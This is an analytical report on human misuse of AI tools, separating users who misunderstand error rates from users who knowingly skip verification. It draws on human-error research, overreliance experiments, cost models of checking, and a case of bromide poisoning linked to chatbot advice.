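# Misuse of AI tools: misunderstanding the risk and knowingly accepting it

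## Two kinds of misuse and why the difference matters

People misuse AI tools for two main reasons. Some misunderstand what the tool can do or how often it fails. Others roughly understand both but go ahead anyway, because the safe way of working takes time or money and the risk seems worth taking. Accident researchers have made a similar distinction since the late 1980s, mostly in studies of drivers and industrial plant operators.

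The two kinds of misuse can look the same from the outside. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot to draft a document with references, then file it with a court or send it to a client without checking the references. One believes that the chatbot looks facts up, roughly as a search engine does. The other knows that a language model can hallucinate, meaning that it can present false content as fact, such as a court case that does not exist, but he has a deadline and checking would take all afternoon. If the chatbot gave both of them the same text, the documents would not show which user was which, and a fake reference would do the same harm to anyone who relied on it.

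A warning that chatbots invent references would probably give only the user who thought the chatbot looked them up a new reason to check, because the user with the deadline already knew. He might respond to software that checks references in ten minutes, a fine, or a filing system that rejects any reference without a match in a database.

Misunderstanding is misuse by a user who is wrong about what the tool can do or how often it fails. Informed risk-taking is misuse by a user who understands the risk roughly correctly and accepts it. A user with optimism bias falls somewhere between the two. He may know the tool's failure rate but still judge his own chance of a bad outcome to be lower than the evidence supports, and often lower than other people's.

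### What counts as misuse

Misuse is using a tool outside the conditions in which it is safe or permitted, without aiming to cause harm. This definition excludes a fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails. It includes a driver who reads messages while a driver-assistance system steers, because he accepts a risk to other people but does not want to hurt them.

Much writing on AI safety uses "misuse" in nearly the opposite sense. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, misuse means that the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI helps carry it out. Other works include accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) puts a user's reliance on false medical advice under safety and hostile attacks under security. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, counts users who unknowingly misuse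 a system among the sources of unintentional harm.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) defines a misuse case as a way that someone could misuse a system "either intentionally and maliciously, or unintentionally and accidentally". The user with the deadline fits neither description, because he skipped the check on purpose but hoped that nothing would come of it. The guidance also quotes a term from the draft EU AI Act that does cover him, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is misuse that a maker can expect from ordinary human behaviour, whatever the user's motive, and the law may require the maker to plan for it.

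Research on automation has an older definition of misuse. In 1997, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how people will perform around it, which makes misuse and disuse more likely.

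That definition leaves open whether the overreliant operator knows better. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, write that people who misuse automation "inadvertently" violate the assumptions on which it works. In one of their cases, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. On this account, the problem is poor calibration, a mismatch between how reliable a user thinks a tool is and how reliable it is. Lee and See call it overtrust when the user's trust exceeds what the system can do.

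Operators can also misuse automation knowingly. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, allow for both misunderstanding and knowing misuse. An operator may fail to notice that there is a choice between the automated and the manual way. An operator who does notice may misjudge how well each would do, which they call an appraisal error, or knowingly pick the option with the worse expected outcome, which they call an action error. Appraisal errors are close to misunderstanding. Action errors match informed risk-taking less closely, because the outcome that is worse for the task may be better for the operator, and this conflict is often the whole problem.

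In this report, overreliance means accepting a tool's output or action when it is wrong, or without the checking that the task needs. This is slightly wider than the definition researchers usually use. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites several studies that define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions, which is convenient for an experimenter who knows the right answers. But under that definition, a user who never checks anything overrelies only when the tool is wrong. If the tool gets one draft in five wrong, only one of her five unchecked drafts counts as overreliance, though she treated all five the same way.

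### Errors and violations

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person intended. If the person didn't mean to act at all, the act was involuntary and hardly counts as an error. If the person meant to act but the actions didn't go as planned, the error was a slip (doing the wrong thing) or a lapse (forgetting to do the right one). A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed their goal, the plan was bad, and the error was a mistake. For example, a junior doctor might leave a dose unadjusted because they don't know that patients with kidney disease need a different one.

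Reason became interested in violations later, because of the Chernobyl disaster. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he describes them as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent" departures from safety procedures. The person means to break the rule but not to cause an accident. Reason puts sabotage in a separate category. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, makes much the same distinction, defining an error as an unintended action or decision and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure.

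Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations can all put unchecked AI text in front of a reader. A person might attach the first draft instead of the corrected one (a slip) or forget to check the references as planned (a lapse). They might decide that no check is necessary because they think the chatbot looks things up (a mistake), or know that a check is necessary and skip it (a violation). Slips and lapses matter least here because they involve neither a false belief about the tool nor a willingness to take a risk. Misunderstanding the risk is a kind of mistake, and knowingly accepting it is a kind of violation if there is an accepted safe practice to violate.

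In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) tested whether errors and violations are distinct kinds of behaviour. They gave 520 drivers a questionnaire on how often they did various wrong things at the wheel, then looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. They found three: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations, while women reported more of the harmless lapses, though the researchers note that women may have been more honest about them. Reason and colleagues concluded that errors come from the way people process information, whereas violations have to be explained by social and motivational factors, and argued that the two therefore need different remedies.

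The study didn't test its conclusion about remedies, since nobody in it received one. A questionnaire can show that people who speed are not especially likely to misread signs. It is reasonable to infer that eye tests won't stop people speeding, but that still needs a trial. Safety authorities have adopted the conclusion anyway. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, sorts unsafe acts into slips and lapses, mistakes, and non-compliance to help find ways to reduce each. For slips, for example, it recommends standardising the design of controls.

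The statistical split has held up fairly well. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995), a small replication with 135 drivers in Western Australia, also found three groups, but slightly different ones: general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015) reports that errors and violations almost always come out as separate factors across the many versions of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ). It also reports a correlation of .24 between self-reported violations and speed recorded by instruments, against −.08 for self-reported errors. This evidence is useful because the speeds were not self-reported.

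It is much less clear which of the two is more dangerous. In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) surveyed over 1,600 drivers and found that a tendency to commit violations predicted accidents, while a tendency to make errors or have lapses did not. Later evidence doesn't support extending this result to AI and concluding that the informed risk-takers are the ones to worry about. When de Winter and colleagues pooled the studies, violations and errors had similarly small correlations with self-reported accidents, at .13 and .09. They argue that small correlations are inevitable here because accidents are rare. In their simulation, with an average of half an accident per driver, even a perfect measure of each driver's liability would correlate with accidents at only .58. In *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor*,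 af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman (2015) found much larger effects in studies where drivers reported their own accidents than in studies that used records, and put the true correlation for violations very close to zero.

A more basic objection is that the line between the two is arbitrary. In *Errors and violations as factors in accident causation*, written for a 1996 conference on traffic psychology, Rothengatter pointed out that both terms mean a deviation from normal driving, and that nobody had a usable account of what normal driving is. Researchers were deciding in advance which behaviours were errors and which were violations, and then studying the behaviours they had sorted. He thought this mattered in practice because the way to correct a driver depends on why the driver deviated. De Winter and colleagues, for example, note that speeding falls with age in police records, but the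 rate of sign and signal offences stays roughly flat after about 30. They suggest that older drivers often run signals because they see less well or cannot divide their attention, which would make these offences errors in Reason's scheme, although the police record them as violations.

The objection is stronger for AI tools than for cars. Drivers have a highway code, but chatbot users have no agreed standard for how much of an answer a careful person would verify before using it in a memo. Some workplaces and courts have set rules, but many have not.

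Reason himself saw a second difficulty. People can know they are breaking a rule without knowing the risk. He calls deliberate violations by people who are wrong about the danger "misventions", for mistaken circumventions. His main case is the Chernobyl operators, who shut down one safety system after another, apparently without understanding the basic physics of the reactor. An employee who ignores a company rule against unchecked AI text because he thinks the tool never errs has likewise both broken a rule and misunderstood the risk. The choice of remedy depends more on what he believed about the tool than on whether he knew about the rule.

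### The decision to skip a check

One way around the missing standard is to ask what the user believed and what the user stood to lose. A person facing a task has three options, as *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) sets them out: do it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and verify it. Once a draft is on the screen the choice is mostly between the last two, and a simple rule describes it. Let c be the cost of checking, p the chance of an error as the user believes it, and L the user's own loss if an error gets through. The user skips the check when

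**c > p × L**

The right-hand side is the loss the user expects from skipping the check. (The rule generously assumes that a check catches every error.) Since p is a belief, it can be far from the truth. L also leaves out external harm, meaning harm to people other than the user. External harm is common. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on AI incident records, which found that the victims are often third parties, groups or society at large.

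In this example with invented numbers, three different people end up doing the same thing. For each of them, a check costs $400 and the true chance of an error is 0.20.

The mistaken user would lose $5,000 if an error got through, and she believes the probability of this, p, is 0.01. She therefore expects to lose $50, which is less than the $400 cost of checking, so she skips the check. Her true expected loss is $1,000, so by her own standards she should have checked.

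The optimist would also lose $5,000 if a draft were wrong. He knows that the tool generally gets one draft in five wrong, but he puts his own rate at one in 50 because he thinks he writes good prompts and is good at spotting nonsense. He therefore expects to lose $100 and skips the check. His true expected loss is also $1,000.

The informed user would lose only $1,500 from an error. She correctly believes that p is 0.20, so she expects to lose $300 if she skips the check. The check costs $400, so she skips it, which is the right choice for her own finances. However, each error also does $3,000 of external harm, which raises the expected cost of skipping to 0.20 × $4,500, or $900, more than twice the price of the check. Without the external harm, it would be hard to say what was wrong with her choice, unless she had promised someone a check or a rule required one.

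People don't do this sum in their heads, but there is some evidence that they behave as if they did. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed the wrong advice less often when the AI's explanation was easier to check, which is a change in c, and when a correct answer paid more, which is a change in L. Solving a maze for a small bonus is very different from working in a law office, but both effects are in the direction the rule predicts, and they count against the view that overreliance is simply how human minds work.

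*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how much time is lost when a worker has a wrong belief about p. The worker chooses how many minutes to spend checking, and a longer check is more likely to find an error that is there. Suppose the AI errs m times as often as the worker believes, and finding an error takes κ minutes on average. If the AI errs often enough that even this trusting worker does some checking, the false belief loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task, counting the time someone later spends dealing with missed errors. With κ at 5 minutes and m at 10, the worker saves about 12 minutes of checking, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses less, about 7 minutes.

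Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its actual value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This shows the mechanism in one language model with explicit costs, but he says it does not directly show anything about people.

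*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an informed user, a worker with correct beliefs and no biases whose employer has more at stake than she does. She chooses whichever suits her best among doing the task by hand, giving it to the AI unchecked, and giving it to the AI and checking the result. Workers who are good at catching errors become more valuable to the employer. Some who are bad at it rationally hand the work over with little or no checking, which leaves the employer worse off than before there was any AI. A small change in ability or in the effort involved can be enough to switch a worker from one way of working to another. When workers in the model also overestimate the AI, more of them leave the employer worse off. The two kinds of misuse can therefore occur in the same person, and their effects can add up.

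The paper uses one clinician, who diagnosed 38 cases alone and with an AI, only to illustrate how real data might fit the model. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases (44.7%). With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases (39.5%) and took about a third less time. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, but they show the pattern to expect when the person who saves the time is not the person who bears the consequences of the errors.

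### What each remedy changes

Each remedy works on a different part of the rule. Education changes the believed p. Friction, meaning a step, delay or prompt that makes unsafe use slower or more effortful without preventing it, adds a cost to skipping. Easier checking lowers c, and penalties raise L. A hard limit is a restriction in the tool or its setting that the user cannot choose to pass, such as a refusal, and it removes the option to skip altogether. (A lockout is a hard limit that withdraws a feature for a time after unsafe use.)

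We can use the invented numbers to work out how large a change it would take for checking to become the better choice for each user. Each row changes one factor and keeps the rest the same.

| | Mistaken user | Optimist | Informed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to lose by skipping | $50 | $100 | $300 |
| Learns that the general error rate is 0.20 | starts checking | no change | no change |
| Friction needed | over $350 | over $300 | over $100 |
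| Cost of checking needed | under $50 | under $100 | under $300 |
| Own loss per error needed | over $40,000 | over $20,000 | over $2,000 |

Education is all the mistaken user needs, because it raises his expected loss from $50 to $1,000. The optimist already accepted the general figure, so a lesson has to change what he believes about himself, which is harder. The informed user has nothing to learn. Accurate education can even backfire. A nervous user with $1,500 at stake who believes that half of all drafts contain an error expects to lose $750 and checks every time. Once she learns the true rate, her expected loss falls to $300 and she stops checking.

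Penalties run the other way. A fine of $3,000 per error, equal to the external harm, adds $600 to what the informed user expects to lose, and she starts checking. It adds $30 for the mistaken user. She has no objection to the fine, she just doesn't expect to pay it. This holds for any numbers: a user discounts a penalty by the same false p that led her to skip the check. (Users also discount it by the chance that nobody notices the error, which weakens penalties for everyone.)

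Reason was sceptical of penalties for a different reason. He thought that people break rules when the benefits are immediate and the bad consequences remote, and that making the safe procedure quick and workable does more good than punishing harder. In the terms used here, he preferred lowering c to raising L. He cites a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variation in rule-breaking, while four other factors, including the quality of planning and whether the operator saw a better way to work, accounted for 64%. This comparison somewhat overstates the support for his view, because one of the four factors was the operator's own estimate of how likely he was to break the rule, which one would expect to predict rule-breaking anyway.

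In the table, friction and easier checking also change the informed user's behavior most readily, because she started closest to the threshold. That depends on the numbers chosen, since a mistaken user with more to lose would be closer to it. A prompt that makes the mistaken user wonder whether the references exist also changes her p as well as her costs. The rule treats friction only as a nuisance, which probably understates its value.

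A hard limit works on all three users because it does not depend on what they believe or stand to lose. But it also restricts people who don't need it. A fourth user, for example, faces the same $400 check and the same true error rate of 0.20, but her draft is a low-stakes internal note. An error would cost her $1,000 and nobody else anything. She correctly expects to lose $200 by skipping the check, and a hard limit makes her spend $400 to avoid that loss.

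## How users come to misunderstand what a tool can do

The mistaken user in the earlier example believed that her tool got one draft in a hundred wrong, when the true figure was one in five. Nobody had told her this. Users work out such figures for themselves, from what they know about people, from how an answer reads and from how past use seemed to go, and all of these can mislead them. (Product names and advertising can mislead them too, most visibly with cars.)

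### Judging AI by human standards

People usually judge someone's ability from a few examples. Anyone who can solve a hard equation can surely add two fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the term "human projection" for the habit of reasoning about AI in the same way. In their model, a user's idea of how hard a task is for an AI is a weighted average:

**perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI**

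If λ is 0, the user sees the AI's strengths and weaknesses as they are. If λ is 1, he assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school maths test and measured how many adults got each one wrong. They put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. It got 82% right, and it missed roughly one in five questions whether people found them easy or hard. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict how well it would do. The average prediction fell from about a 90% chance of success on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, so participants trusted the chatbot too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Another 222 people made predictions about a random human, and the most optimistic tenth of them gave almost the same predictions at each level of difficulty. Participants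 seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths.

The overestimate on easy questions probably matters more for misuse, because few people check an answer they think anyone could get right.

Single answers also swayed participants' expectations in ways that the questions' difficulty for humans did not justify. According to the paper's regression estimates, a correct answer to one of the hardest questions raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a correct answer to one of the easiest. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered them more than a wrong answer to a hard one, but by only about 5 points.

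More experience didn't fully solve the problem. In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and saw each result. Humans were better at the grade-school problems (78% correct, against 66% for the AI) and much worse at the high-school ones (23% against 66%), so the best policy was to give the grade-school problems to humans and the high-school ones to the AI. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The share who split the work correctly was also higher with the black box, at 73% against 55%. This sample had only 117 people, and in an earlier sample of 309, fewer participants gave the black box everything but the correct split was no more common, perhaps because participants misjudged which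 problems people find hard. Still, the result is consistent with the concern in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) that general-purpose models foster an "illusion of universal competence".

Projection can also make people trust a tool too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice on the website ParentData.org. Everyone saw three helpful answers and then two useless ones, but some saw understandable mistakes and others saw strange ones. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, because a person might mishear the question that way. Advice on brands of baby food is a strange one. Participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes. Of the participants who saw those,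 39% asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a list of articles, and 1.3% (about 6 people) went on to use it. Among those who saw the understandable mistakes, the figures were 49% and 3.3% (about 15 people). Since most of Dewey's answers are useful, the parents who chose not to use it were making the opposite mistake to overreliance, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

People reacted the same way to a very different system. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI 72.6 on average when it missed people in a way that seemed plausible to a human, and 50.8 when the miss seemed implausible.

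### Taking fluency for accuracy

People often hesitate when they don't know an answer, and listeners use that as a clue. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, argues that the fluency and confident structure that make an assistant pleasant to use can also make users feel less need to check it. After a short trial of the system, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking.

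*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also see advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time and people with it 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions where nothing was at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it.

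People may knowingly copy an unreliable answer when mistakes carry no penalty, so low accuracy alone wouldn't show that participants misunderstood the tool. The second experiment gives better evidence because 812 people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were correct, which is very good calibration if we read the scale as a percentage. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were correct. Other participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Among them, those with AI still reported average confidence of 73.5, with 17% of answers correct. By a rough calculation from these figures, they lost about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about 1 cent. People who knowingly take a risk don't usually report high confidence while losing money, which suggests that these participants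 misunderstood the tool.

Participants with money at stake asked for advice slightly less often (4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 for the others) and got more answers right, so some of the reliance was due to lack of effort.

The experiments have two limits. First, the advice was nearly always wrong, unlike in most people's experience of chatbots. Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton business school, varied the AI's accuracy in 2026 experiments. Their participants also accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time and were more confident than people working without AI, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Second, Marcoccia and colleagues never varied the wording of the advice, so they can't say that fluency was the cause. They suggest that people may instead trust AI in general, or may find it easier to commit to an answer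 when one is already on the screen.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes a little closer to isolating the effect of the explanation's text. Its participants judged whether AI-generated answers were right. Those who saw an explanation from a language model relied on the answers more, and spotted fewer errors, than those who had only the source document. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though, oddly, they didn't trust the explanation itself any more than other participants trusted the document. These results don't contradict the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, because the explanations here also recommended a verdict.

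People who trust a chatbot don't necessarily stop checking its answers. Some may look things up out of habit, however much they trust the tool. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier research on trust and reliance had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

### Use without feedback

Practice may do little to correct a user's misunderstanding of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from the summer of 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only choices. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics,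 but their average score was 49%.

Daily users were 27% of the sample, which implies that about half of the other respondents said they understood the basics, and that this group as a whole scored about 48%. The share claiming to understand the basics was therefore some 30 points higher among daily users, but their scores were almost the same. The researchers conclude that use appears to raise confidence faster than knowledge. That may be right, but a survey of different people at one time can't rule out that confident people use AI more. The respondents also came from an online panel rather than a random sample. And the test used general statements about AI, so it didn't measure whether respondents knew how often a tool fails at their own jobs. Someone might know that well without being able to say how a language model works.

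Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) help to explain why practice might teach users so little. Participants had repeated conversations with an AI adviser that was either helpful or misleading, and they learned to discount a misleading one only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Some uses of AI provide feedback on their own, since it is easy to notice when a program doesn't run. But someone who asks about a historical date or a tax rule may never find out that the answer was wrong, and will remember the chatbot as having helped.

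### Overestimating the time saved

Users can also be wrong about what they gain. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. In the first study, one group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while another group, who had to do the tasks, used it for 47%.

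The second study compared predicted with actual times. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They predicted their time without AI fairly accurately (99 seconds predicted, 93.7 actual), but they expected to take 43.3 seconds with AI and actually took 86.2. On the easier version of each task, AI made people 10 seconds slower. People spent most of their time with AI writing the prompt rather than waiting for and reading the reply, so a better model would only partly close the gap.

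In the third study, some participants did two tasks with AI and others did them alone, and then everyone chose whether to use AI for the next tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This could be inertia, because the choice came immediately afterwards. The participants were also paid survey-takers with little reason to care about the result.

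Using a chatbot to add 27 and 56 wastes time but isn't dangerous. Overestimating the time a tool saves can still lead to misuse, because checking the output has to take less time than the tool saves. A user who expects to save 56 seconds has time for a 30-second check. If the tool really saves 7 seconds, it is only worth using without that check, and she may not realize this until she already has the answer. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, participants who expected the system to save them more time were also somewhat more willing to accept its output unchecked (a correlation of .30), although the paper attributes this mainly to general enthusiasm for AI.

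### Watching a tool that rarely fails

A long run of good answers is a sensible reason to trust a tool more, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A tool that fails on one task in 50 has a 36% chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure. A user who has seen no failures could easily be using a tool that will fail several times in the next year.

A run of good results also leads people to check a tool's output less closely, which researchers on automation call complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed both complacency and the uncritical acceptance of automated advice to the way people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for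 controlling AI output in high-stakes fields, draws on visual search research which found that people often miss items that seldom appear. As a tool improves, its remaining errors become rarer, and human inspectors miss a larger share of them.

A better tool can let fewer errors through even if its readers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a tool errs in 10 of every 100 drafts and a reader catches nine of the errors, so one gets through. If the tool improves to one error in every 100 drafts and the reader now catches only half of the errors, one gets through in every 200 drafts. Her weaker checking is more dangerous where each error does serious harm, or where an organisation has relied on her to catch nine in ten.

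Software that asks for permission runs into the same problem. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asks users to approve each command or change to a file. Over time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". But users who approve fewer steps don't always supervise less. Another Anthropic study, described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, looked at millions of interactions and found that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking everything to stepping in when something looked wrong, which only works for errors that look wrong.

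Complacency is also the hardest of these effects to classify. A user may stop checking the tool's output because he has misunderstood the tool and now believes it doesn't fail, or because he is bored, even though he would give a good estimate of its failure rate if asked.

### Beliefs that go out of date

Even an accurate understanding of a tool soon goes out of date. The 82% that ChatGPT 3.5 scored on school maths in 2023 is a poor guide to current models, which are far better at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT in that period famously could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and someone who still judges chatbots by that failure will expect too little of them. People can just as easily expect too much, for example if they read about what the newest model can do and assume that the free assistant on their phone can do it too.

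In a small check, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle that a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. Step 3.5 Flash had got nearly all of them wrong. Someone who learned about "AI" from one of these models would therefore be badly wrong about another, even though they were in use at the same time. A model that answers five similar questions correctly can also fail the sixth. Six questions about films can't give an error rate for legal research or medicine. The participants in the experiments never learned which model was advising them, and people who use AI inside a search engine or an office program often don't know which model they are using either.

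### What people notice and what they miss

Most people know that chatbots make things up. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August and September 2025. They wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, each based on one of 12 ways generative AI fails. Half the participants read only the beginning of a scenario, in which someone uses Waso, and had to describe something that could go wrong. About 27% of the answers described hallucination, and about 28% described output that was poor in other ways, such as wordy or robotic text.

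Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data. They also rarely mentioned that a tool might not disclose its limits, or that people might use it for something its makers had not anticipated, and these two omissions matter more for misunderstanding. In one scenario about undisclosed limits, a user asks what to do about a dog with diarrhoea, and Waso recommends putting the dog down and lists nearby clinics. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they can see in the output, which sometimes include hallucinations. A tool's failure to say that it was the wrong thing to ask does not appear in the output.

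These numbers measure what came to mind, not everything people knew. Participants were asked for something that could go wrong, and most scenarios put them in the role of the user, so malicious use was probably less likely to occur to them. When they instead read a complete account of a failure, they tended to rate failures caused by users as the most likely to happen in real life. Everyone who read about students having a chatbot write their essays thought it very likely. The sample was also unusually experienced, since 93% had used generative AI. Even so, one participant wrote that AI is "non biased and fact based".

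### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He later explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. He had no psychiatric history, but he came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

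The report establishes that he ate bromide, that it poisoned him, and that he named ChatGPT as a source of the idea, but not what ChatGPT told him. The doctors never saw the conversation, and inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that such an answer was possible, but not that he got one like it or what a current model would say. A single case also can't show how often this happens.

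His use of the chatbot was misuse in the sense used here. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to terms that say the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and tell users not to rely on its output as a sole source. Misunderstanding is the most likely explanation, since he was trying to improve his health and had nothing to gain from knowingly risking poisoning. What he misunderstood is less clear. The doctors think the text he read about swapping chloride for bromide probably concerned another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been accurate, and a warning that chatbots sometimes get facts wrong would not have told him what he needed to know.

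## Why users who know the risk go ahead anyway

Unlike the man who poisoned himself with bromide, who had nothing to gain from the risk, people who knowingly take a risk usually gain something, most often time. Some also feel they have little choice, because nobody could finish their work within the rules.

### Routine, optimising and necessary violations

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, James Reason describes routine, optimising and necessary violations. Routine violations are habitual shortcuts that develop where the approved method is clumsy and nobody punishes the shortcut or rewards following the approved method. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people make across a city park when the paths don't follow the routes they want to walk. For example, if a firm tells its analysts to open every source that a chatbot cites, an analyst who habitually opens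 the first two and trusts the rest is committing a routine violation.

People commit optimising violations to seek excitement, relieve boredom or show off. Reason's example is a ship's officer who sails too close to another vessel to demonstrate his skill. A programmer might switch off the permission prompts on a coding agent and leave it running overnight, mainly to see how much it can build. Workplace surveys tend to cover deadlines and efficiency, so it is hard to say how common this motive is.

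A necessary violation occurs when a job can't be done without breaking the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters, who coupled wagons together, to stand between moving wagons. But some couplings were too short to attach except at the moment the wagons met and their buffers compressed, so a shunter had to be standing between them. Reason writes that an unacceptable number of shunters died each year. He thinks such conflicts are common in older industries, because they add a new prohibition after each accident while the work stays the same. With AI, a manager might want summaries of 300 documents by Friday and require a person to compare every AI summary with the original, but give nobody the time to do it.

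Necessary violations can turn into routine ones. People who break a rule to get a job done often find the new way easier and keep doing it.

### Noticing errors without checking for them

*AI and the Future of Work* (Policy Institute at King's College London, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey by the polling company Opinium of 899 British university students and 837 UK workers, all of whom use AI. Asked how often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by looking at original sources, only 43% of the students and 44% of the workers said "always" or "usually". Opinium also asked whether AI had "ever produced work or content you used" with any of six problems, and 85% of the students and 65% of the workers reported at least one.

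Many people therefore seem to know that AI output can be faulty and use it unchecked anyway. If 85% of students had encountered a problem and 56% checked no more than sometimes, at least 41% must have been in both groups.

However, the six problems included bland text and the wrong tone, which nobody would find by looking up a source. Only 37% of students had come across factual errors, and 31% had come across made-up sources, quotes or statistics. The share who had come across false content could be from 37% to 68%, depending on how much these two groups overlap. If it was 37%, all of those students could be among the 43% who usually check.

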